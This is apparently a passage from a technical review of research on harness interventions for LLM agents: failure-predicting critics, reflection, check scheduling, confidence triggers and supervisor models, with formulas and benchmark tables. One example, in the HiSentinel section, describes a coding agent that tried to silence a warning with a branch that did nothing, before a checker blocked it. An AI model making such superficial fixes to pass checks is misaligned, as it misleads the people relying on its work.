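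A controller that keeps correcting the agent can also take over the task. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SURE-Act, a controller that repeatedly chooses whether an agent should ask the user, search, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. It learned from examples in which the agent continued alone after a single correction, so its training doesn't cover the effects of repeated corrections. The harness therefore returns control to the agent once the controller has proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Of five rules for limiting corrections, only this one still showed a benefit after the researchers reweighted the results by type of task.

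A high risk of failure isn't enough to justify a response. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two runs can be equally likely to fail but differ greatly in how easily the agent can recover. If the agent has only opened the wrong file, it may well notice and open the right one without help.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when interventions help. An agent attempts the same tasks with and without them, and three rates describe the results:

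- *p* is the share of tasks that fail without interventions.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that become successes with interventions.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of the original successes that become failures.

Interventions save a share *p* × *r* of all tasks. The agent would have solved a share 1 − *p* alone, and interventions spoil a fraction *d* of those. Therefore,

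change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

This is positive when *p* × *r* is greater than *d* − *p* × *d*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*r* + *d*) > *d*, so interventions help only if

*p* > *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

If the two rates are equal, the agent has to fail more than half of its tasks before interventions are worthwhile.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen3-8B on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed 89.3% of the time without interventions, with a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. The agent's failure rate was above this, so interventions helped, even though they spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded:

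0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.060 = 0.047

This is a gain of about 4.7 points. For an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks, the same recovery and disruption rates would be disastrous:

0.30 × 0.12 − 0.70 × 0.56 = 0.036 − 0.392 = −0.356

Its success rate would fall by about 36 points, from 70% to 34%.

This second calculation assumes that *r* and *d* stay the same for a different agent, which they may not. Even for the same agent, they didn't carry over well to the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, where it failed 94.2% of the time. With the pilot's rates, the formula predicts a gain of about 8 points there, but the largest gain was 2.8 points. The formula always matches the runs used to calculate its rates, so it has to be tested on new tasks.

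The pilot was also small. Its figures are consistent with 150 runs (three attempts at each task), of which 16 succeeded without interventions. Nine of those 16 failed with interventions. With so few successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters.

Some recoveries and disruptions happen by chance, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On average, chance produces as many recoveries as disruptions, so it doesn't bias the overall change. But it inflates both rates, which is another reason not to apply them to a different agent. To control for chance, *ReplayRCA* (2026) continues the run five times with a replacement action and five times from the same point with the agent's original action, then counts only the difference in outcomes.

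### A critic that made agents worse

In their main experiment, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a critic that predicts whether a run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. They then used it with three agents on HotpotQA, ALFWorld and GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that require web searches and other tools.

When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the harness intervened, up to three times per run. One version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The other left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure and that the agent should reconsider.

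The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
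| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

The researchers also tried both responses after calibrating the critic's probabilities, which made four versions. Even with the best of the four, MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA, which had only 30 tasks. The losses on HotpotQA are much clearer for MiniMax than for the other two agents. The largest gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, with a *p*-value of 0.014, but adjusting for the four versions would raise that to just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

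Some of the damage came from agents that abandoned a correct answer. Asked for the Cantonese slang term for Westerners that means "ghost man", Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters instead, which was marked wrong. In another case, it identified at once which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*, but the interventions set off a series of searches and it ran out of steps before answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

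Vasudev and colleagues report that every disruption they analysed affected a run in which the agent would have succeeded within its first step or two. But this can't be the whole explanation if Qwen's other results are reliable. When the harness could intervene only after step 5, Qwen scored 53% on HotpotQA, still 4 points below its result without a critic, although a gap that small could be chance.

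#### How accurate the critic really was

The paper concludes that an accurate critic isn't enough, but this critic was probably much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. Without the critic, Qwen solved 58 of the 100 HotpotQA tasks in one set and failed 42. With the critic, 78 runs had three or more interventions, so at least 36 of those runs were on tasks Qwen could solve alone. In a comparison at the same intervention rate, Qwen scored 51% with the critic and 49% with random interventions. The AUROC came from only 21 test tasks, and it doesn't show how many good runs will cross a 60% threshold.

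Vasudev and colleagues estimated what would happen on HotpotQA if the critic predicted every failure perfectly, so that the harness intervened only in runs that were going to fail. With no disruptions, the formula reduces to *p* × *r*, and the three agents would gain between 4.0 and 7.7 points. Qwen would gain the most, but would still recover only about 18% of its failures. Better predictions would therefore prevent a lot of harm, but they wouldn't make these interventions much better at repairing a run.

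For comparison, the researchers ran the agent twice and let a perfect judge choose the better result, which raised success by 6.7 to 11.0 points. A real judge would also make mistakes, but choosing between finished attempts doesn't interrupt any of them. *Last Step Matters* (2026) offers some evidence from working systems for waiting until a run has finished. With a similar number of steps, a method that intervened at that point was more accurate than one that paused the agent midway to reflect and replan, for both models and on all three benchmarks tested.

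#### Running a pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions to estimate the failure rate (*p*), recovery rate (*r*) and disruption rate (*d*). They recommend switching interventions on only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. If the disruption rate is higher than the recovery rate, they suggest choosing between complete attempts instead.

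Even a 50-task pilot would probably reveal a collapse like MiniMax's. A pilot is less useful for detecting gains of 2 or 3 points, and the researchers warn against using rates from one kind of task to predict results on another. Their own rates for each agent are also hard to use. An appendix lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax across HotpotQA and GAIA, which would nearly cancel out, but MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both benchmarks.

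### Telling the agent what is wrong

The interventions in that experiment were deliberately minimal. The agent learned that it might be failing but not why, so it had little information to help it decide what to change.

A more detailed message doesn't necessarily solve this. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's score on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it scored without a critic. MiniMax's score fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. An explanation from the same model may be wrong, and added detail then gives the agent more wrong information to act on.

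*RIPPLE* (2026) tests the content of the feedback more directly by continuing coding runs from the same point, with the same files and number of remaining turns, and changing only the critique. A critique that diagnosed the problem and suggested a direction raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points compared with no critique. A generic critique of similar length and style raised it by only 2.2 points, so most of the benefit came from the diagnosis rather than from extra text or a pause to think. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered the recovery rate by 14.2 points and caused the agent to break more passing tests.

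HiSentinel, the system that checks coding actions before they run, also gives specific advice. In one run, an agent tried to silence a warning by adding a branch. The branch did nothing, so the program would still have reached the code that issued the warning. HiSentinel blocked the edit and returned advice to make a more focused change. The agent then moved the relevant check earlier, and the program passed its tests.

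On 50 software tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared HiSentinel with SWE-PRM, which gives the agent feedback after every five steps. Both used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to advise the same agent, Qwen3-Coder, which solved 15 of the tasks without advice. The last three columns show the results of applying the formula to their counts.

| | Tasks rescued | Tasks spoiled | *r* | *d* | Failure rate needed |
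|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 8 of 35 | 1 of 15 | 23% | 7% | 23% |
| SWE-PRM | 1 of 35 | 6 of 15 | 3% | 40% | 93% |

With an agent that failed 70% of its tasks on its own, HiSentinel helped and SWE-PRM hurt. Vasudev and colleagues had argued that *r* and *d* depend mainly on the agent. But the two interventions produced very different rates with the same agent and tasks, so the kind of intervention seems to matter a great deal.

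The researchers judged 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Its success rate may be higher more because the agent could ignore bad advice than because false alarms were rare. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that specific feedback can also reduce false alarms. Specific feedback cut the rate at which a critic wrongly blocked actions to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with generic feedback.

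HiSentinel's results are sensitive to small changes. When a change meant only to save computation altered a few of its verdicts, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger agent, HiSentinel raised the success rate on the same tasks from 60% to 66%, or only three more tasks.

### Repair or another sample

When a revised answer is better than the original, the model may have found and fixed its mistake, or it may have just answered the question again and happened to do better. *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, published in July 2026, tries to distinguish these explanations by comparing models with people. Both answered a set of questions, then saw an earlier answer and decided, without any new information, whether to keep or change it.

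In the main task, the models received a maths question with a chosen answer, which could be wrong, and had to pick which of four explanations matched that answer. The last column comes from a separate test in which the harness gave the model feedback on whether its first choice was right, without revealing the correct one.

| | First choice correct | Correct after review | Wrong choices fixed when told |
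|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 83.0% | 88.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 41.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 33.4% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 16.8% |

People improved, while the models barely changed or got slightly worse. The researchers then ran each model ten more times, either having it review its first choice or having it answer again without seeing that choice. The results were statistically indistinguishable for four of the five models, and Claude did 2 points worse with the review. This is the main reason to describe reflection as producing another sample.

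Yet the models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong choice as a right one, a sign that they could detect errors. The changes didn't help much overall, partly because the models could replace one wrong choice with another.

In the test in the last column, the models don't need to notice errors. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Claude clearly beat this, and Mistral and Llama did much worse. All the models kept at least 97% of their correct choices when told that they were right, so for the weaker models much of the benefit came from not changing correct answers.

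On a second task, rating film reviews from 1 to 10, all five models moved further from the true rating after reviewing their answers. Part of this was due to the prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When told to change a rating only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and the harm shrank but didn't disappear. On questions about the order of events, Claude gained 1.8 points from reviewing compared with answering afresh. This gain was statistically significant, although the paper states that there were no significant gains.

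According to the paper, a model can't become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own answer, which contains no new information about the question. But the people in the experiment improved without new information, presumably because they got more out of the question by thinking about it again, and the argument doesn't rule out that a model could do the same. The models tested were also fairly old. Two newer ones, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 points after review, but the study has no results for the strongest models of late 2026.

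Agents can show a similar effect when they act. Xiao and colleagues repeated their ALFWorld test with a version in which the harness looked at the room again but hid the result from the agent. Among tasks where the agent's information was out of date, showing it the result saved ten, and eight of those were also saved when the result was hidden. In those eight, interrupting the agent was enough for it to succeed, even though it learned nothing new about the room. A fair test of a reflection step should therefore compare it with a fresh attempt or a similar interruption, not just with the original result.

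#### More activity, similar results

In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) tested three ways of having a 7-billion-parameter model list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 conference papers. A fixed workflow processed each paper once. Two agents could also retry poor results and use notes from earlier papers. One agent judged its results with fixed rules, and the other also had the model write reflections on them.

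The workflow produced 158 records, the agent with rules 165, and the agent with written reflections 168. The workflow's log had 7,084 lines, while the two agents' shared log had 50,189 lines and mentioned retries 2,222 times. The agents logged far more activity but each produced at most ten more records than the workflow, and the researchers had no answer key to check whether the extra records were correct.

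The agent with written reflections found 30 records that the workflow had missed but missed 20 that the workflow had found, a net gain of 10. A second run of the workflow might have differed from the first by roughly as much, but each system ran only once, so the study can't show whether it would.

The logs also show why some retries were unproductive. In one case, an agent found no datasets in a 50-page paper about the mathematics of decision-making, gave its own work a score of 0.10, searched the paper twice more and still found none. Judging by its title, the paper was theoretical and may not have used any datasets, in which case the first result was right. In another case, the agent had relied on the start of the paper. The written reflection included this diagnosis and the correct advice to look in the sections on experiments, but the agent couldn't follow the advice because it had no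 tool for opening a particular section.

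## When and how often to check

A harness can check an agent's work after any step. A check may catch a mistake, but it can also disrupt work that was going well, so the harness needs a rule for when to run one. The table compares five such rules.

| When the check runs | What triggers it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | The agent has finished a plan | Obstacles that only appear during the work, such as a page that no longer exists |
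| After every step | Each new step | Errors that only show across many steps; it also interrupts the most good work |
| At fixed intervals | A count of steps | Errors that do their damage between two checks |
| When the agent seems uncertain | Low stated confidence, or low probabilities for the words it writes | Mistakes the agent makes confidently |
| When a trained monitor expects a benefit | A prediction that intervening would improve the result | Situations unlike those in its training data |

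*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety checks, points out that checking a whole plan requires a complete plan, while checking one action at a time can't cover actions the agent hasn't proposed yet.

### Checking the plan

*PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews an agent's plan before the agent starts work. The reviewer gets a short list of typical planning errors, because a vague request to find flaws could lead it to speculate. To make the list, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each practice question three times and kept those with both successes and failures. A language model then identified what the failed plans lacked. After merging and some manual editing, three errors remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the request, choosing a tool that can't do the job, and reading sources too superficially.

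If the reviewer finds one of these errors, the agent rewrites the plan. The agent can also ask for a new plan during the work, and that plan goes through the same review. If the agent hasn't made a new plan recently, the harness forces one at steps 6 and 12, so the method also includes a fixed-interval check.

On 165 GAIA tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 46.1% without *PreFlect* and 58.2% with it, at about 18% more cost. *Reflexion* and *Self-Refine*, which review work after the agent has done it, both reached 49.7%. Removing either part of *PreFlect* lowered its score, to 50.3% without the error list and 51.5% without re-planning during the run.

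The reviewer found a serious flaw in 74% of the plans it saw. Some of these were probably false alarms, but they do little harm at this stage because the agent has no work to lose. This fits the *Agent Planning Benchmark* results, in which reviewing improved open models' whole plans but often made their single next steps worse.

One GAIA task asked for the meaning of a symbol on a personal website. The site had since closed, which no review of the first plan could have revealed. The agent ran into missing pages for 14 steps before it made a new plan to fetch an image of the old site from a web archive. The reviewer objected that the agent's tools couldn't retrieve images. The agent then read the archived page's source text instead and had the answer by step 18.

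### After every step or every few steps

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out the best spacing between checks for an idealised agent. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*. After every *k* steps, a perfect evaluator checks the batch, at a cost equal to *c* steps, and the agent redoes the whole batch if any step in it was wrong. A batch passes with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so the average cost of each finished step is

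cost = (1 + *c* ÷ *k*) ÷ (1 − *e*)^*k*

Longer batches need fewer checks, but the agent has to throw away more work when a check fails. If a check takes as much work as *c* steps and each step has a probability *e* of going wrong, total work is lowest when the number of steps per batch, *k*, is about √(*c* ÷ *e*).

If a check takes as much work as one step and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is about ten steps, and each finished step takes 1.22 steps of work on average. Checking after every step would raise this to 2.02, and checking every 50 steps would raise it to 1.69. If a check took four times as much work, it should run about half as often. The rule applies only when part of the work of a check is fixed, however many steps it covers. If all of that work grows in proportion to the steps covered, checking after every step is best.

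In practice, evaluators make mistakes and errors tend to cluster, so harness developers can't set the checking interval by calculation alone. Some choose a short interval. *PIVOT* (2026) has the agent answer three questions after every three rounds of tool calls: whether the tool returned what the agent expected, which parts of the plan remain, and whether to change its approach.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for checking the work of a coding agent built on MiniMax-M2.7. In this paper, a check means that the agent proposes several next actions and a model picks the one to run. The table gives results on 500 software tasks, with five proposals per check and costs relative to the agent without checks.

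| When the check ran | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every five steps | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The success rates are too close to rank the schedules, because each schedule ran only once and the agent's score without checks varied by about 1.4 points between runs. The costs differ much more clearly, and checking every step cost more but barely improved the success rate.

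Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score each proposed action. The agent considered alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. With MiniMax, the share of tasks solved rose to 77.2% and the cost rose by 9%, not counting the small model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the small model's training data, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3%. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the score threshold for MiniMax on some of the test tasks.

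More checks could make the results worse. On a subset of 202 tasks, one version of the small model raised the score from 68.5% to 72.3% by stepping in at only 0.5% of steps. When it chose the action at every step, the score was 67.2%. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the model's training examples contrasted very different actions, whereas proposals from a single agent often differ only slightly.

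Knowing about the checks can also change how an agent works. When the researchers told MiniMax that an evaluator would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them varied, it solved only 70.2% of the tasks. Its behaviour changed most near the start of the run, as it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

#### Events instead of intervals

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which certain events trigger checks. A small model operates the computer while two even smaller monitors read its recent reasoning and actions. One monitor looks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated clicks, and if it finds them, a large model takes over. The other looks for milestones, which are steps that complete a significant part of the task. At each milestone, the large model compares the latest screen with the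 user's request and takes over if the work has gone off course.

The researchers compared event triggers with running the large model's check every 3, 5 or 7 steps, using whichever interval worked best. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 as the large model completed 58.2% with event triggers and 55.1% with fixed intervals. On WebArena's web tasks, AgentTrek-32B with GPT-5.2 completed 58.8% with event triggers and 52.5% with fixed intervals. Event triggers also cost less on both. Wei and colleagues think fixed intervals did worse on the web tasks because those take only about ten steps, so a check every five or seven steps can easily come too early or too late.

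Timing may not explain the whole difference, since the event-driven version could also hand a stuck agent's work to the large model without a check. The milestone monitor is also unreliable. Compared with a larger model's labels, it found 65% of the milestones, and about 41% of the steps it flagged weren't milestones.

*CheckVLA* (2026), a robotics study, isolates the effect of timing better because it keeps the number of calls at about ten per attempt. Making calls in response to a trigger instead of at regular intervals raised the average success rate from 27.6% to 31.5%.

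### When the agent seems uncertain

A harness can also trigger a check when the agent reports low confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026), the agent rates its confidence in each action from 0 to 1 and explains any doubts. The rating and explanation both stay in its context window. If the confidence is below a threshold, typically set at 0.8 or higher, the harness holds the action back and prompts the same model to address those doubts.

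The model then writes three new proposals, and the harness picks the action with the highest total confidence. Two proposals for the same action at 0.6 each would beat a single proposal at 0.9. If the winning score is still too low, the model tries again with the full history of the run instead of only the recent steps.

On ALFWorld, the agent completed 63.6% of tasks without reflection, 66.4% with routine reflection and 74.3% with the confidence-triggered method. On WebShop, where an agent must find and buy the right product in a simulated store, the figures were 29.3%, 33.4% and 42.9%. More than half of the confidence-triggered method's gain over no reflection on ALFWorld may come from sampling extra answers, since a method that sampled several answers without reflecting on them reached 69.5%.

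Zhang and colleagues write that their method corrected 14.3% of the failures and lost 3.6% of the successes. Those figures make sense only as shares of all tasks, because the difference between them is exactly the 10.7-point gain on ALFWorld. On that reading, the method fixed about 39% of the runs that would have failed and caused about 6% of those that would have succeeded to fail. Both rates are much better than those for the bare warnings that Vasudev and colleagues tested.

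A threshold of about 0.9 gave the best trade-off between cost and success. At 0.95, the agent re-checked trivial steps, and costs rose steeply for little extra success. Reflection tended to raise the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so higher confidence after a check doesn't mean the agent has fixed the problem.

A confidence trigger can't catch a mistake the agent has no doubts about. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) tries to cover this gap by combining two triggers. The agent can request a review, and the harness also schedules reviews, spacing them further apart while the run looks stable.

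### When an intervention would help

Even a well-founded doubt is a useful trigger only if intervening at that point would improve the result. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested this by intervening everywhere. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, in which the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They then replayed each run up to every step except the last, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. They tried four kinds of message:

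- a reflection on how the current state relates to the goal, as in *ReflAct*
- a critique with a corrected action, from a critic that could test the work in a copy of the environment
- the next action, written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash
- advice from a model that had read a list of common failures in earlier runs

This produced about 82,000 continuations. The resulting table gives, for every step and kind of message, the final score with the intervention minus the original score.

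#### Finding failing runs and finding the right step

The researchers calculated 14 measures of uncertainty, mostly from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Taken together, they identified failing AppWorld runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. They were much worse at showing where in a failing run to intervene, and the measures best at detecting failure were generally not the best at locating a useful step.

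One measure was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its step was correct. It was among the weakest measures at detecting Gemma's failures and slightly worse than chance at detecting Qwen's, but it was the most consistent predictor of where help worked. Even so, when the steps in a failing run were ranked by this measure and by how much they actually benefited from the failure-list advice, the correlation between the two rankings was typically only 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement.

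Finding the mistake doesn't identify the best step for intervening. In the Gemma runs on AppWorld, the first step that a judge considered wrong was usually in the last third of the run, while the most helpful place to intervene was in the middle. Intervening at a step judged wrong helped less than intervening at one judged correct. The best step also depended on the kind of message, and a step where a critique worked well was often a poor place for a reflection.

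On successful AppWorld runs, intervening at a random step lowered the average score with every kind of message, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Each run scores 1 or 0, so about a third of Qwen's successful runs became failures with the worst kind of message. Some of those runs might have failed on a second attempt even without the intervention.

#### A monitor with a limit on harm

Li and colleagues used their table to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". It uses the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number to predict how much an intervention at that step would change the final score. During a run, the harness intervenes at the first step where the predicted gain reaches a threshold. A second version waits until the run has finished, then rolls it back to the step with the highest predicted gain and intervenes there. Both versions use the advice based on earlier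 failures, since choosing a different kind of message for each step didn't improve the results.

The threshold is set to limit how many successful runs the monitor may disturb. Suppose there are 100 successful training runs and the limit is 10%. For each run, the researchers note the highest gain the monitor predicts at any step, then set the threshold so that only ten runs reach it. They chose limits between 5% and 30%, based on which gave the best overall score in training. The limit isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks, but it helped, since letting the monitor intervene in nearly every run reduced the monitor's gain in nine of 12 settings.

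The 12 settings combine the three benchmarks, the two agents and the two versions of the monitor. The monitor improved the score in all 12, by 7.8 points on average. It also beat the best of five existing triggers in 11 of them, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. The table compares the version that works during the run with the confidence trigger from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*.

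| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Confidence trigger | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 65.6 |

Much of VoS's average gain comes from ALFWorld. Across the eight settings on the other two benchmarks, VoS raised scores by an average of 3.8 points, and on AppWorld it raised Qwen's score by only about one point.

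The confidence trigger did little for Gemma, probably because the model's stated confidence was 1.0 at 86% of steps. But Li and colleagues tested only the trigger, without the original method's stored doubts and multiple proposals. The original experiments also included stronger models, such as GPT-5.1, whose stated confidence may be more informative.

Training the monitor to predict whether intervening would help, rather than whether the run would fail, made a large difference. With the version that reads finished runs, Gemma scored 73.4% on AppWorld when the monitor predicted benefit and 69.3% when it predicted failure, compared with 69.0% with no intervention. This helps explain why the accurate failure predictor in *The Intervention Paradox* was of so little use.

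The method takes a lot of work to set up, because it needs a new table of outcomes for each agent, type of task and kind of message. It also needs the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to its words at every step, so the researchers could study only open models.

### A quick judgement before a costly one

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen and colleagues also trained a supervisor on the results of its interventions, but made the first judgement much simpler. After each step, the supervisor reads the task and the work so far and answers yes or no to whether it should step in. The harness compares the probabilities of the two words, which takes a single pass through the model. The same model reasons at length and writes an intervention only if "yes" is likely enough.

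The researchers took steps from earlier runs, tried several interventions at each one and compared the results with letting the agent continue alone. They used these comparisons to train the quick judgement to pick out the steps where intervening changed the result most, for better or worse, and to train the written interventions to improve the result.

Shen and colleagues compared supervising an agent during its work with having the same supervisor plan the task beforehand and with having it review the answer afterwards. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, answered questions by searching Wikipedia, and Qwen3-8B supervised it. The table shows the change from an average F1 score of 42.7 over seven question sets.

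| When the supervisor acted | Untrained | Trained | Agent turns when trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | +1.0 | +3.2 | 8.8 |
| During the work | +1.8 | +6.7 | 6.2 |
| After the work | −1.1 | +2.2 | 6.8 |

Training the supervisor raised the gain from supervision during the task from 1.84 to 6.66 points. The trained supervisor intervened only 0.93 times per task, compared with the 6.4 turns the agent took without a supervisor. When the researchers let it intervene as often as possible, the gain reached 17.11 points. The supervisor is a stronger model than the agent, so at that frequency it may have been doing much of the task itself.

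The results were quite different when an untrained supervisor monitored a team of five agents with different roles. The supervisor could add a note to the work that one agent passed to the next, or reject the work and require another try. Intervening on about a quarter of the turns lowered the score by 1.04 points. Intervening at every handoff lowered it by 7.14 points and increased the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. A trained supervisor raised the score by 3.90 points at the lower frequency. When it intervened at every handoff, it raised the score by 5.34 points and the team took 11.9 turns per task.

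Frequent intervention therefore amplifies the supervisor's effect, whether good or bad, so a developer should test a supervisor at a low frequency before raising it. These experiments used small models on search questions, and a supervisor of this size would probably help stronger agents less.

### Checks that reasoning models make unprompted

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often stop partway to re-check a calculation without any instruction from the harness. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in maths solutions by four open models. Around a third of the steps were reflections on earlier work. In solutions by Qwen3-8B, roughly half of those reflections were re-checks of an existing result, and most of the others reconsidered the overall approach.

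Between 85% and 95% of the re-checks only confirmed what the model had already worked out. Models also reflected most on the easiest of the problem sets measured, so the amount of checking didn't match the need well. Still, a check that finds an error one time in ten can be worth making. When Long and colleagues suppressed every re-check they detected, solutions became 11% to 13% shorter on average, but accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

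The paper's own method suppresses only some re-checks. When a small classifier detects that the model is about to start one, the harness looks up the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000 past re-checks. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model that the result is fine and to move on. The wording matters because after a weaker sentence, such as "No need to check", the model sometimes started the same check again and got stuck in a loop.

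| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 81.4% | −8.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 83.5% | −8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 65.8% | −7.8% |

The paper's summary reports a saving of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from suppressing every re-check. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

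*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduces reflection by changing the model's internal activity. The researchers compared this activity at the start of reflective steps and at the start of other steps. The average difference gives a direction, which they can subtract at the start of each step to make reflection less likely or add to make it more likely. In one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reflection took up 23% of the reasoning tokens on the GSM8k maths problems and 36% on the harder MATH-500 set. The table shows the effect of the strongest reduction in the main results.

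| Model | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.1% to 88.3% | −48.5% | 86.0% to 82.1% | −31.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 95.2% to 95.1% | −43.2% | 91.4% to 89.2% | −32.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 96.5% to 96.4% | −32.4% | 93.1% to 92.7% | −20.9% |

The two smaller models lost more accuracy on the harder problems, while QwQ-32B lost little on either set. More reflection raised the Llama model's score on MATH-500 by only 0.9 points and used 50% more tokens.

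Yan and colleagues also found that the Llama model's next-word predictions were, on average, less certain just before it reflected. This suggests that uncertainty helps trigger re-checks, although *Self-Verification Dilemma* shows that this uncertainty is often unfounded.

All of these models are older than today's frontier models, and the tests covered single questions, mostly in maths. The models also re-checked their answers without any outside evidence. If the airline assistant repeats its own reasoning about Delta's rule, it will probably confirm its first answer. Opening Delta's page again brings in outside evidence, so these studies give no reason to suppress that check.

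### Setting rules by type of task

AWS's *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* recommends scoring each first output cheaply, with a short rubric applied by a small model or a simple rule, and running full reflection only if the score is too low. The harness should record the type of task each time, so that the developer can see where reflection improves the work and switch it off where it never does. AWS also recommends capping rounds and tokens, and reviewing all the thresholds every month, or every quarter for stable workloads.

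The guidance comes without test results, but parts of it fit the research well. AWS advises basing the threshold on a separate model's assessment instead of the agent's stated confidence, which would have been of very little use to a harness running Gemma. AWS also suggests giving verification to smaller, faster models, which is riskier. The 4-billion-parameter model in *SWE-VERIFIER* was useful, particularly after training, but the 8-billion-parameter reviewer in Tanveer's maths pilot made no difference to the answers.

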